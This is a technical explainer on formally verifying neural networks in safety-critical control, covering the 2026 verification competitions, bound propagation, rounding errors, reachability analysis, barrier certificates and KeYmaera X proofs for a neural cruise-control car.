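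α,β-CROWN won, as it did in 2025. It adds branch and bound to linear relaxation and runs on graphics processors. It solved 3,164 tasks, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 92% and no wrong answers. Ladner and colleagues conclude that combining fast linear bounds with branch and bound remains the best approach.

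SuperSimple is a baseline for measuring how much branching adds. It searches for a counterexample and then tries linear relaxation, but never branches. It found 1,007 counterexamples, close to the winner's total, but only 544 proofs.

The overall share flatters the tools, because almost a third of the tasks involve tiny sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters (adjustable numbers), and the two leading tools solved all of these. The individual benchmarks vary much more. This table gives the winner's results on some of them:

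| Benchmark | What the network does | Parameters | Inputs | Tasks | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | advises aircraft how to avoid a collision | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| LSNC-ReLU | controls a simulated quadrotor | 275 | 6 | 80 | 100% |
| MetaRoom | recognises objects indoors | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | 100 | 99% |
| Traffic signs | recognises road signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 45 | 80% |
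| CIFAR-100 | classifies small photos | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |
| VGGNet-16 | classifies larger photos | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 100% |
| ViT | classifies small photos with attention | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 62% |

Verifying the ACAS Xu networks has become much faster. When researchers first verified them, the tasks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools solved all 186 tasks, with a limit of about two minutes per task.

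LSNC-ReLU is the closest to learned dynamics because it includes a network trained to imitate the motion of a quadrotor. The property concerns the stability of the controller and the learned model together. The two leading tools each solved all 80 tasks, proving the property in 68 of them. No other tool proved it in any task, even though the network is tiny.

The 80% solve rate on the traffic sign tasks is less encouraging than it looks, because all 36 solved tasks ended in a counterexample. In every case, changing each pixel's brightness by at most 15 steps out of 255, and sometimes far less, made the network misread the sign. No tool found a proof for any of the 45 tasks. The benchmark's three networks use only +1 and −1 as weights to save energy, so the result may not apply to other networks that read signs.

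### Large inputs and large networks

A proof about an image usually covers only very small changes to it. In MetaRoom, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees. Proofs at this scale are useful for comparing tools, but they don't cover the much larger shaking of a camera on a moving car.

Bounds get looser as the input range grows. If the input of a ReLU lies between $-r$ and $r$, the upper line is $r/2$ above the ReLU at zero, so doubling the range doubles the error. A wider range also leaves more ReLUs whose inputs could be either positive or negative, and the errors from each layer carry into the next. When a controller uses the network repeatedly, the loose output range of one step also becomes the input range of the next.

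A verifier can handle VGGNet-16's 138 million parameters because the input range is small. The tasks start with changes to a single pixel, which leave most of the network's ReLUs decided. The winner needed less than half a minute for 15 of the 18 tasks, but over 17 minutes for each of the other three.

Engineers can train networks to be easier to verify, but these networks are less accurate. Ladner and colleagues list several for CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes. With changes of up to 2 brightness steps per pixel, the networks classify about 84% of the photos correctly, and the verifier can prove that the right answer doesn't change for 60 to 66%. With 8 steps, the figures fall to about 57% and 35%. A pedestrian detector that lost this much accuracy to become easier to verify could make a car more dangerous.

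A network's job in a car or surgical robot largely determines whether today's verifiers can handle it. The learned part of the racing car model in CAPE takes a short history of speeds and commands, so its input is closer to that of ACAS Xu than to a photo. Verifying a small network of this type is realistic if it uses simple layers. Object detectors are harder to verify. The competition's version of YOLO, a popular detector, has a much smaller main network than the original and takes images of 52 × 52 pixels. The winner proved 66 of 72 properties, each requiring the network to keep finding an object after small changes to the image.

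World models that generate video are far beyond this range. GAIA-1, a driving model built by the British company Wayve in 2023, has more than 9 billion parameters, about 65 times as many as VGGNet-16. A single full-HD camera frame contains 6.2 million numbers, about 41 times as many as an input to VGGNet-16. The surgical video model of Zbinden and colleagues generates 12 frames at a time, so even stating a property of its output in terms of pixels would be awkward.

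### Attention and normalisation

Attention layers, which many recent driving and video models use, also make bounds harder to prove. Attention sets how strongly each part of the input influences the others. It multiplies numbers that all depend on the input, and no pair of straight lines fits a product well. Interval arithmetic gives loose bounds even for $x \cdot x$. When $x$ is in [−1, 1], it gives [−1, 1], although a square is never negative. Attention also uses exponentials and division, which need their own approximations.

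Some types of normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network, are harder to verify than others. Batch normalisation uses fixed values from training once the network is in use, so the verifier can treat it as a multiplication and an addition. Layer normalisation divides by a value that the network computes from the current input, so the verifier also has to bound a division.

The ViT benchmark avoids some of these problems. Its networks have only two or three layers with three attention units each, and use batch normalisation in place of layer normalisation. They classify only about 60% of the photos correctly, and the task is to prove that a change of one brightness step per pixel doesn't alter the answer. Even though these networks are about 2,000 times smaller than VGGNet-16, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on more than a third of the tasks.

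Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 ViT tasks, in about a second each. This may be a real advance, but the benchmark is poor evidence either way. Its designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, so a program that always answered "safe" would have scored the same. ACT also gave 10 wrong answers on other benchmarks.

### Rounding errors

The bounds so far apply to a network that calculates with exact numbers. Computers round, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 is slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). The order can change with the processor, the software library and the number of inputs processed together.

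Szász and colleagues therefore distinguish a proof about the mathematical network from a proof about the network as it runs on a particular computer. They built networks to behave differently on different computers. One classified 98% of handwritten digits correctly at one numerical precision and 0.1% at another. Each of the eight verifiers they tested missed the bad behaviour of at least some of these networks.

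Networks that nobody has tampered with are a much smaller worry. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a simple type of proof for image classifiers. If the winning class leads by a margin $m$, and a change of size $\varepsilon$ to the image can reduce the lead by at most $L\varepsilon$, the answer is safe as long as

$$m > L\,\varepsilon$$

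For three normally trained networks, Murray found false proofs only for image changes of about 0.00000004 to 0.000002. A search at the usual sizes of 0.14 to 0.3 found none. After Murray altered the weights to magnify rounding errors, false proofs appeared at the usual sizes too. They affected 0.25% of the proved images for one network and 7.9% for another, though both networks were almost as accurate as before.

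To account for rounding error, Murray computes a separate bound on it and requires the margin to exceed that bound as well. The check still takes milliseconds per image and loses few proofs on most of the networks, but it only covers networks with simple layers. Another option is to fix every detail of the computer, including the order of the additions, and have the verifier follow them exactly. Szász and colleagues also mention fixed-point arithmetic, in which the rounding error has a known limit. Verifiers can also examine the program code instead of the mathematical network, and *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 test programs with known answers for this purpose.

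For a carmaker that trains its own networks, rounding matters far less than model error. A 4% error in braking used up the whole spare metre in the earlier example, and rounding errors are thousands of times smaller. Rounding becomes a serious concern if the network comes from a supplier that the carmaker can't fully trust.

### Checking the verifiers' answers

Rounding also made counterexamples harder for the competition's organisers to confirm. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on the given input, but Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, found that the same counterexample could break the rule on one computer and satisfy it on another.

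The 2025 results were scored twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting counterexamples that missed by up to 0.000001. With the tolerance, the number of wrong answers from SobolBox, a tool that judges networks by sampling, rose from 55 to 437. Another tool, NNV, went from no wrong answers to 19 and swapped places with a competitor.

A numerical tolerance for counterexamples can make two opposite answers count as correct. Suppose a network breaks a rule if its output reaches 1, and its highest possible output is 0.9999995. One tool can correctly prove that the network never breaks the rule. But another tool can submit the input that produces 0.9999995, which counts as a counterexample if the tolerance is 0.000001.

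The organisers tightened the check on counterexamples in 2026. The input must now lie exactly within the permitted range, and they run the network on it with fixed software. If the output actually breaks the rule, the counterexample is valid and any tool that reported a proof loses points. If the output only comes within 0.0001 of breaking the rule, the tool that submitted the counterexample still earns its points, but tools that reported a proof no longer lose any.

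This compromise still leaves some contradictions. On an adaptive cruise control benchmark with 50 tasks, α,β-CROWN earned points for 34 proofs and Vibecheck for 17 counterexamples, and neither tool lost points. These add up to 51, so the tools must have given opposite answers on at least one task, probably because a counterexample fell within the tolerance.

Proofs are harder to check than counterexamples. If a tool wrongly answers "safe", the organisers usually find out only if another tool finds a counterexample. The SoundnessBench benchmark contains deliberately hidden counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth overall, lost points on 8 of the benchmark's 60 tasks. The organisers eventually want every tool to write out its proof so that a separate program can check it.

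## Computing every state the learned model can reach

A bound on a network covers a single prediction, but verifying that a car brakes safely requires a long chain of predictions, each starting from the result of the one before. Reachability analysis extends the bound across these steps. It starts from a set of states and computes, at each step, a set that contains every state the car could be in.

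### From one set to the next

The controller $\pi$ picks an action in each state and the dynamics $f$ turn it into the next state, so together they form one function, $g(x) = f(x, \pi(x))$. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial, describes the verifier's task at each step. Given a set $\widehat X_t$ that contains all the possible present states, it has to find a set with

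$$\widehat X_{t+1} \supseteq g(\widehat X_t)$$

The new set is an over-approximation, because the exact one is intractable to compute for nonlinear dynamics and neural controllers.

Suppose a car is 45 to 46 metres from an obstacle, drives at 19 to 21 m/s and must stay at least 2 metres away. The verifier first bounds the controller's output over this whole box of states and finds that it always brakes at 6 to 8 m/s². Then it pushes the box through the dynamics. In a crude model with steps of half a second, distance and speed change as follows:

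$$d' = d - 0.5\,v, \qquad v' = v - 0.5\,a$$

The smallest new distance is 45 − 10.5 = 34.5 metres and the largest is 46 − 9.5 = 36.5. Every state in the new box satisfies the constraint, so the verifier bounds the controller over this box and repeats. If the braking range stays the same until the car stops, it gets:

| Time (s) | Distance (m) | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 to 46 | 19 to 21 |
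| 0.5 | 34.5 to 36.5 | 15 to 18 |
| 1.0 | 25.5 to 29 | 11 to 15 |
| 1.5 | 18 to 23.5 | 7 to 12 |
| 2.0 | 12 to 20 | 3 to 9 |
| 2.5 | 7.5 to 18.5 | 0 to 6 |
| 3.0 | 4.5 to 18.5 | 0 to 3 |
| 3.5 | 3 to 18.5 | 0 |

The car always stops at least 3 metres away, so the proof succeeds. The range of distances has grown from 1 metre wide to 15.5 metres wide, and the car can actually stop at either end of it. The fastest car with the weakest braking stops 3 metres away, and the slowest with the strongest braking stops 18.5 metres away.

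The boxes also contain states that no car can reach. After half a second, the box includes a car 36.5 metres away still driving at 18 m/s, but a car that far away must have started at 19 m/s and slowed to 16 m/s or less. These impossible states do no harm in this example, but in others they lead to further impossible states at each step, until the computed set touches an obstacle that no real trajectory comes near.

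A proof in discrete steps also does not cover the moments in between. If the steps are half a second apart, a car at 20 m/s travels 10 metres between checks and could clip a kerb on the way. Tools for continuous motion therefore compute a flowpipe, a chain of sets that covers every moment of each interval.

### Why the sets swell

The classic example of artificial growth is a small square that circles a point. *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026) uses a square 0.1 wide, centred at (1, 0), that moves according to $x' = y$ and $y' = -x$. The same equations describe a weight on a spring, with $x$ as its position and $y$ as its speed. The true set rotates without growing.

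A verifier that stores upright boxes can't represent a tilted square, so after each step it draws a new upright box around it. If the square has turned by an angle $\theta$, the new box is wider by a factor of

$$|\cos\theta| + |\sin\theta|$$

A turn of 45 degrees widens the box by a factor of about 1.41. After eight such turns, the true square is back where it started and still 0.1 wide, but the box is 1.6 wide. This growth, called the wrapping effect, is worse with smaller steps because the verifier draws more boxes. With 360 turns of one degree, the box widens by a factor of about 480.

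Cars and robots rarely move in such neat circles, but their variables mix in a similar way. When a car points slightly left, it drifts left and the controller steers right, so errors in heading and position keep turning into each other. Tilting the box helps. In an example from *Lagrangian Reachabililty* (2017), a box aligned with the long and short axes of an elliptical set encloses much less extra space than an upright one.

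### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to split the starting set into smaller boxes, analyse each separately and combine the results. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning*, Shen and Chou (2026) reduced the volume of one reachable set from 92 to 28 by splitting the input into eight parts, which increased the computing time on a graphics processor from 0.002 to 0.005 seconds. As with a single network, splitting takes much more computation when there are many variables. The improvement can also be small. For a simulated arm with ten joints and 40 state variables, splitting into 512 parts narrowed the computed range of the arm's tip in one direction from 1.23 to 0.90, while 100,000 sampled motions covered a range of 0.63.

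Another option is a better shape than a box. A zonotope consists of a centre $c$ and a list of line segments $g_i$ along which a point can shift:

$$\Big\{\, c + \sum_i \beta_i\, g_i \;:\; -1 \le \beta_i \le 1 \,\Big\}$$

Rotating a zonotope only rotates its segments, so the circling square causes no waste. But every step through a neural network adds new segments to cover the approximation error, so the tool has to reduce their number from time to time. *RAZeR* (2026) points out that the wrapping effect returns if the tool does this by repeatedly replacing segments with a box. Polynomial zonotopes also allow products of the $\beta_i$, so the shape can bend. This suits curved motion, but the tool has to store more terms and eventually merge them.

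A Taylor model keeps a formula for how the present state depends on the starting state $x_0$:

$$x_t \in p(x_0) + I$$

Here $p$ is a polynomial and $I$ is an interval that covers the polynomial's error. To find $I$, the tool starts with a trial interval, runs the motion equations with it and checks whether the result fits inside. If not, it tries a wider one. Because $p$ records which distances go with which speeds, it excludes most impossible combinations. But the polynomial can be large. With 12 variables and terms up to the fifth degree, each state variable needs 6,188 coefficients, so Shen and Chou keep only the linear terms and a few that involve time. With this simplification, they computed 100 steps for a simulated swarm of six quadrotors, with 72 state variables, in 0.2 seconds. The computed position ranges were on average 1.37 times as wide as those of 100,000 sampled flights.

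These methods can still lose precision each time they pass a set from one step to the next. A verifier can avoid some of this loss by unrolling, which means treating several steps as one deep network and bounding that network. Unrolling more steps takes more time and memory, as Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) report in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*. For a simulated lane-following car, 20 rounds of training with verification took 10 seconds with 5 steps unrolled and 186 seconds with 20. As a compromise, they unrolled a few steps at a time and passed a box from each block to the next, which cut the time for 20 steps to 25 seconds.

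A verifier can also work backwards from the unsafe region. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) compute a set that contains every state from which the system might enter the unsafe region one step later, then two steps later, and so on. If the starting set lies outside all of these sets, the system cannot reach the unsafe region within that many steps. A backward step usually takes more computation than a forward one because many different states can lead to the same next state, and the verifier has to find them all. The method searches the whole operating range, draws a box around the candidates, and repeats the search inside each new box until the box hardly shrinks.

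Akinwande and colleagues combine the two directions but rely mainly on forward analysis. For a simplified car over 50 steps, they compute 47 steps forward from the start and 3 backward from the unsafe region. The proof succeeds if every forward set avoids the unsafe region and the last one also avoids all the backward sets. This avoids computing the final forward steps, when the sets have had the most time to grow.

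### The 2026 competition with known equations

A yearly competition tests verification tools on complete loops of controller and machine. Four tools took part in 2026: CORA, which uses polynomial zonotopes; CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach, which use Taylor models; and immrax, which uses intervals and polytopes. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the results on 12 benchmarks. In each benchmark, a neural network controls a machine, and the tools receive the machine's exact equations of motion.

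The cruise-control benchmark is the closest to everyday driving. A car follows another in the same lane, and each car has a position $x$, a speed $v$ and an acceleration $a$, which change according to

$$\dot x = v, \qquad \dot v = a, \qquad \dot a = -2a + 2a_c - 0.0001\,v^2$$

Here $a_c$ is the commanded acceleration and the last term is air drag. A network with five layers of 20 neurons computes the rear car's command. Every 0.1 seconds it takes as input the set speed of 30 m/s, the desired time gap of 1.4 seconds, the car's own speed, the distance to the lead car and the difference between the two cars' speeds.

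At the start, the lead car is at 90 to 110 metres and drives at 32 to 32.2 m/s. The rear car is at 10 to 11 metres and drives at 30 to 30.2 m/s. Neither is accelerating. The lead car then receives a constant command of −2 m/s². For the next five seconds, the distance must satisfy

$$x_{\text{lead}} - x_{\text{rear}} \;\ge\; 10 + 1.4\,v_{\text{rear}}$$

All four tools proved this, in 0.12 seconds (immrax), 0.5 seconds (JuliaReach), 2.9 seconds (CROWN-Reach) and 3.2 seconds (CORA). The immrax time is for a slightly different problem, in which the controller reacts continuously instead of every 0.1 seconds. This difference changed the result on a pendulum benchmark, where the other three tools proved the specification but immrax found a violation, because the controller fails when it acts continuously.

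Other benchmarks were much harder:

| Benchmark | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.12 s | 0.5 s |
| Simplified car reaches a goal | 4 | 8 s | 11 s | – | 7 s |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, ordinary controller | 4 | 412 s | 135 s | – | no proof |
| Same robot, controller trained on sets | 4 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 33 s | 8 s |
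| Quadrotor holds its height | 12 | 33 s | 3,466 s | – | no proof |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | no proof | – | – | no proof |

(A dash means that the report lists no result.)

CROWN-Reach needed nearly an hour for the quadrotor because it split the starting set into 1,024 parts. JuliaReach could prove the same property only for starting ranges 100 times narrower. In the docking benchmark, simulated flights looked stable, but CORA's reachable set became extremely large over the 40 seconds. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the speed constraint, which is nonlinear in the state variables. The speed limit rises linearly with the distance to the other spacecraft, but speed and distance are both square roots of sums of squares.

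The two controllers for the obstacle-avoiding robot are the same size and do the same job. One learned by ordinary trial and error, while the other learned from whole sets of states, which favoured actions that stay predictable when the state is uncertain. CORA verified the second controller about 180 times faster than the first. Engineers who can still choose how to train a controller may gain more from training it on sets of states than from using a better verifier.

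The networks remain small, with at most a thousand neurons and 12 inputs. The set of solved benchmarks hardly changed from 2025, although JuliaReach became several times faster on some of them. Progress is slower than in the verification of single networks, which may be partly because the controller and the machine interact repeatedly. The benchmark of balancing a pole on a cart requires 500 controller decisions in ten seconds. CORA solved it only after shrinking each starting range to 40% of its width.

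### When the dynamics are a network too

When a learned network replaces the equations, the controller and the model are both networks, so $g$ is also a network. This is simpler because the verifier can bound $g$ directly, but the looseness in both networks' bounds now enters at every step.

Wu and colleagues trained controllers for this setting in 2024. Their learned models were small, with two layers of 6 to 16 ReLUs each, and approximated standard equations for cars and quadrotors. They began with controllers that were safe for one step, then trained them to stay safe over more steps. At each stage, they penalised the controller for any starting region whose reachable set touched an obstacle, and they kept a list of near misses from earlier steps so that the controller did not forget how to handle them. If they still could not prove some starting regions safe, they trained a separate controller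 for those regions, and the machine picks its controller according to where it starts.

The table compares the longest horizon they could prove for the whole starting set with the best of five existing methods for training safe controllers:

| Task | State variables | Steps proved | Best existing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car follows a lane | 3 | 80 | 8 |
| Car avoids five moving obstacles | 4 | 50 | 13 |
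| Quadrotor in a plane, fixed obstacles | 6 | 50 | 14 |
| Quadrotor in a plane, moving obstacles | 6 | 50 | 8 |
| Quadrotor in space, fixed obstacles | 12 | 15 | 4 |

Each quadrotor step lasts 0.02 seconds, so 50 steps take one second and 15 steps take 0.3 seconds. The lane-following car starts almost at a standstill, within 0.5 metres of the lane's centre. It must stay within 0.7 metres of the centre, below 5 m/s and within 45 degrees of the lane's direction.

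The gap between 80 and 8 steps overstates the improvement for the lane-following car. With the best existing methods, the verifier could already prove safety for 80 steps from over 99% of the car's starting regions, and only a few regions in the corners failed early. The improvement is more substantial for the quadrotor with moving obstacles. Four of the five existing methods produced controllers that were safe in about 99% of sampled flights, yet the verifier could not prove safety for 50 steps from any part of the starting set. Training a controller to be verifiable closed this gap between sampled and proven safety, but sometimes reduced its reward. In lane following, the verified controller's average reward was 214, compared with 320 to 383 for the others.

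In further tests from ten million sampled starting points, the new controllers stayed safe for full runs of 500 steps in every task. This is encouraging, but the proof covers at most the first 80 steps.

### Plans from a generative model

Many recent robots get their plans from generative models with millions of parameters, far too many for this kind of proof. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (Nath, Yin and Chou, 2025) leaves the planner unverified and checks what happens when a robot follows one of its plans. The planner produces a fixed path, and a small network with two hidden layers of 8 or 16 neurons steers the robot along it, using the differences between the robot's state and the next few points on the path. The verifier unrolls all 100 steps into one network and computes the set of states the robot can reach at each step. If every set avoids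 the obstacles and the last one lies inside the goal, the path goes into a library of verified plans.

When the robot later has to move, the planner proposes a new path and the robot follows the most similar verified path in the library. The robot never executes an unverified path, but the library must contain a suitable one. For one starting region, Nath and colleagues sampled 126 plans from a diffusion model, a type of generative model. Of these plans, 78.5% were safe without the tracking controller and 94.4% were safe with it. The verified plans were safe from every state in the region.

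Two of the experiments used learned dynamics, each modeled by a network with three layers of 64 neurons. The network for a simple wheeled robot was trained on two million recorded transitions, and verifying 10 seconds of motion took 52 seconds. For a planar quadcopter with six state variables, verifying 5 seconds of flight took 60 seconds. The same proofs with the true equations took about twice as long.

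The quadcopter's shorter time can't be compared directly with the other because the two proofs covered different conditions. The proof with the true equations covered starting positions within 0.15 metres of the planned start and disturbances of up to 0.25 per step. The proof with the learned model covered only 0.05 metres and 0.01, and the verifier had to split the starting set into 25 parts instead of 4. The largest case, a quadcopter with 12 state variables, used known equations and took 36 minutes.

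Nath and colleagues also show why testing alone can mislead. In one scenario, a million simulated flights produced only seven collisions, while the reachable set overlapped the obstacle immediately. Such an overlap can be a false alarm, but here the seven collisions confirmed a real danger.

### What the proof covers

All these proofs apply only to the model given to the verifier. Shen and Chou say this about their learned dynamics and suggest enlarging the reachable sets by a measured bound on the model's error. An allowance for disturbances can account for some of that error, but it has to cover every variable that the model predicts imperfectly. In the proof for the learned quadcopter, the allowance was 0.01 for the speeds and zero for position and tilt, so it did not cover even a tiny direct error in predicted position.

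The proofs also hold only for the stated set of starting states. In the cruise-control case, the lead car begins at least 1.8 m/s faster than the car behind. Real traffic often doesn't meet this condition, and a case where the lead car begins at 28 m/s would need a new proof.

The five-second horizon limits that proof even more. Suppose the rear car's controller ignored the lead car and held 30.2 m/s. In five seconds the distance would shrink by about 12 metres, from at least 79 to about 67. The rule requires only 52, so this controller would pass. If the lead car kept slowing down in the same way, the rear car could break the rule less than two seconds after the five seconds end, and crash about three and a half seconds after that.

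A machine can repeat the proof as it moves, each time from its latest measured state, but the computation has to be faster than the motion. Shen and Chou's method meets this requirement, taking 0.2 seconds to cover two seconds of flight, while Nath and colleagues' method is too slow. Repetition alone also doesn't guarantee that another proof will be possible when the current one expires. A car proven safe for the next five seconds may still be heading for a point where braking is no longer enough.

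## Proofs with no time limit

A proof with a five-second horizon does not establish that the system is safe after five seconds. A proof without a time limit can use an invariant, which is a condition that, once true, stays true forever under the system's rules of motion. A verifier has to show that the condition holds at the start, that the motion preserves it, and that no unsafe state satisfies it. None of these steps depends on how long the machine runs.

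### The braking car again

Suppose a car is $d$ metres from a wall, drives at speed $v$ and brakes at a constant rate $b$. Consider the quantity

$$q = 2bd - v^2$$

During braking, the distance shrinks at rate $v$ and the speed at rate $b$, so $2bd$ and $v^2$ both fall at rate $2bv$ and $q$ stays constant. When the car stops, $v$ is zero, so the remaining distance is $q/(2b)$. A car that starts braking with $q \geq 0$ therefore never hits the obstacle. The car that brakes at 8 m/s² from 20 m/s, 26 metres from an obstacle, has $q = 416 - 400 = 16$ and stops with 1 metre to spare, as before.

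A car that holds its speed uses up $q$ at rate $2bv$, which is 320 per second in this example. If the controller makes a decision every $T$ seconds, it may hold the speed only if $q$ will still be non-negative at the next decision:

$$2b(d - vT) - v^2 \geq 0$$

With $T = 0.1$ seconds, this requires 27 metres. The car may hold its speed for another tenth of a second at 28 metres but must brake at 26. A car that follows this rule always reaches its next decision with enough room to brake, so the same argument applies at every later decision, a step that repeated five-second proofs lack.

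The braking rate doesn't have to be constant either. If $b$ is only a lower limit on the braking rate, the speed falls at least as fast as the calculation assumes, so $q$ never decreases. An invariant with $b = 6$ therefore covers every stop in which the braking rate stays at 6 m/s² or more.

### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate extends this idea to systems without such a convenient formula. It is a function $h$ of the state that separates the states the system can reach from the unsafe ones. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, list three conditions for motion that follows $\dot x = F(x)$. With the signs reversed, so that positive values mean safe, they are:

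$$\begin{aligned} h(x) &\geq 0 && \text{for every starting state} \\ h(x) &< 0 && \text{for every unsafe state} \\ \nabla h(x) \cdot F(x) &> 0 && \text{wherever } h(x) = 0 \end{aligned}$$

The expression in the last line is the rate at which $h$ changes as the system moves. To become unsafe, the system would have to cross the boundary $h = 0$ with $h$ falling, but $h is rising everywhere on that boundary. The inequality is strict because a function can be level for an instant and still cross zero, as $-t^3$ does at $t = 0$. The braking quantity $q$ doesn't need a strict inequality because its rate of change is zero everywhere, not just on the boundary.

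Learned dynamics models usually predict in steps, and a step can jump over the boundary. The check then has to cover the whole region where $h \geq 0$. If $g$ combines the controller and the learned model, and the model's prediction can be off by any error $e$ up to a known size, the condition is

$$h(x) \geq 0 \;\Rightarrow\; h\big(g(x) + e\big) \geq 0$$

This involves only one prediction, so no error builds up from step to step. But the region is often much larger than a typical starting set, which loosens the bounds on the network.

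### Learning a certificate

Finding $h$ is usually the hardest part. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes a common approach. A small network learns a candidate from sampled states, and a solver then uses the full equations of motion to search for any state that breaks a condition. Each counterexample goes back into the training data, and the loop ends when the solver proves that none is left. A badly trained candidate wastes time but can't lead to a false proof, as long as the solver is sound. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), language models propose the certificates, and a solver or the proof checker Lean verifies them.

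Kranzlmüller and colleagues merge the two stages. During training, they compute bounds on the network over whole sets of states and penalise any bound that breaks a condition. Once the penalty reaches zero, the network is a proven certificate. They ran the method ten times on each of 13 benchmarks with two to nine state variables, starting from random weights each time. Every run succeeded, with average times between 0.5 and 19 seconds. FOSSIL, a tool that uses the loop, failed in two or three of the ten runs on two of the larger benchmarks, but it took 0.1 seconds on the benchmark where the new method took 19 seconds. The certificates in these experiments were networks with about ten neurons, and the equations were known exactly.

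Certificates built from ReLUs pose a further problem because they have kinks where $\nabla h$ doesn't exist. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, use the fact that such a network is piecewise linear. On every linear piece that the boundary passes through, they check that the motion never points towards the unsafe side. Their condition is exact, so a failed check proves that the certificate is wrong, whereas with earlier methods it could also mean that the check was too strict.

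All of these methods need the equations of motion. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (Wooding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs them from a single recorded trajectory. It also lets the certificate's value get worse for a few steps if it then recovers, which makes a certificate easier to find. But it assumes noise-free measurements and a list that includes every term in the true equations, with only the coefficients unknown. Real sensors are noisy, and for a car near the limit of its grip, the list would have to include the correct tyre law.

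### Permitted actions and the networks that choose among them

Differential dynamic logic offers another route. It describes a machine as a program that mixes ordinary program steps with differential equations. KeYmaera X checks proofs in this logic, which typically have the form

$$\text{start} \;\rightarrow\; [(\text{control};\, \text{motion})^*]\ \text{safe}$$

The star stands for any number of rounds of control and motion, and the square brackets mean that "safe" holds after every possible run. Usually a person supplies an invariant. The prover then checks that the starting condition implies it, that one round preserves it, and that it implies safety.

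The control step can allow any action that passes a test instead of naming a single action. Engineers call the set of allowed actions a control envelope. The car in front of the wall may always brake, and it may hold its speed when the inequality with $T$ holds. One proof covers every controller that stays within the envelope, however it selects actions.

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, use this to verify neural controllers. If $\pi(x)$ is the network's action in state $x$, they need to prove that

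$$\text{invariant}(x) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{permitted}\big(x, \pi(x)\big)$$

The logical proof already covers the motion, so this question concerns only a single run of the network. Software derives the "permitted" formula from the envelope automatically.

The formula contains terms such as $v^2$ and many combinations of "and" and "or", but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions in a fixed format. Teuber and colleagues therefore replace each curved boundary with straight pieces and split the problem into queries that an existing verifier can answer. If the verifier finds a possible counterexample, an exact solver checks it against the original formula. Their method needed 19,000 queries for their aircraft example, where simple rewriting could have produced up to 39 trillion.

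In a cruise-control example with a car ahead at constant speed, the method took 47 to 300 seconds to either prove the network safe or list all its counterexamples. The larger aircraft example used eight networks, each with 270 ReLUs, that advise pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. When the other aircraft flew level, two of the networks were safe in every state covered by the invariant, excluding the advice that no action is needed. The other six each had 5,000 to 50,000 unsafe regions. In one case, a network reversed its earlier advice to climb, which led to a near collision six seconds later.

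### The highway case study

In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) applied the method to highway driving. Their model has a controlled car and one other car in a single straight lane. Neither car reverses or exceeds a speed limit. The other car may accelerate or brake at any moment, by any amount within its physical limits. The controlled car makes a new decision at irregular intervals of at most $T$ seconds. It can always brake at a rate of at least $b$, and the other car can brake at a rate of up to $B$.

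When the controlled car is behind, it may use an acceleration $a$ that won't stop it within $T$ seconds if the gap between the bumpers exceeds the RSS safe distance. This distance is calculated with $T$ as the response time, $a$ as the acceleration during that time, and $b$ and $B$ as the two braking rates. Suppose both cars drive at 30 m/s, both brake at 5 m/s², and the controller acts once a second. Holding the speed then requires a gap of over 30 metres, and accelerating at 5 m/s² requires over 65 metres. If no permitted action is available, the car brakes.

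The proof shows that a car that stays within this envelope never collides, however long the trip, provided a crash wasn't already unavoidable at the start. It holds for all parameter values that meet the model's basic conditions, such as a positive reaction time. KeYmaera X checked the main proof in about 15 seconds. A separate proof covers the case where the car is in front and the safe response is to accelerate. The model includes only two cars, so neither proof covers a car with one neighbour close in front and another close behind, which would need to brake for one and accelerate away from the other.

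Prebet and colleagues trained two neural controllers in highway-env, a simple traffic simulator, to choose between braking, keeping speed and accelerating. Neither stayed within the envelope. In 3.6 hours, the verifier found 14,917 regions where the first network chose a forbidden action. Simulations based on these regions produced 538 crashes in normal traffic, and braking would have prevented all of them. When the car ahead made an emergency stop and only the guaranteed braking strength was available, the network's car crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs. The simulator's cars rarely brake hard, so the network had little chance to learn how to react.

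For the second network, Prebet and colleagues added frequent emergency stops to the training and assumed a fixed braking strength of 5 m/s². The network had no crashes in 1,000 test runs with a braking car ahead. The verifier still found 11,059 unsafe regions, and simulating them with a braking car ahead led to 8,713 crashes. A thousand runs without a crash support only a crash rate below about 3 in 1,000 for starting states like those in the test.

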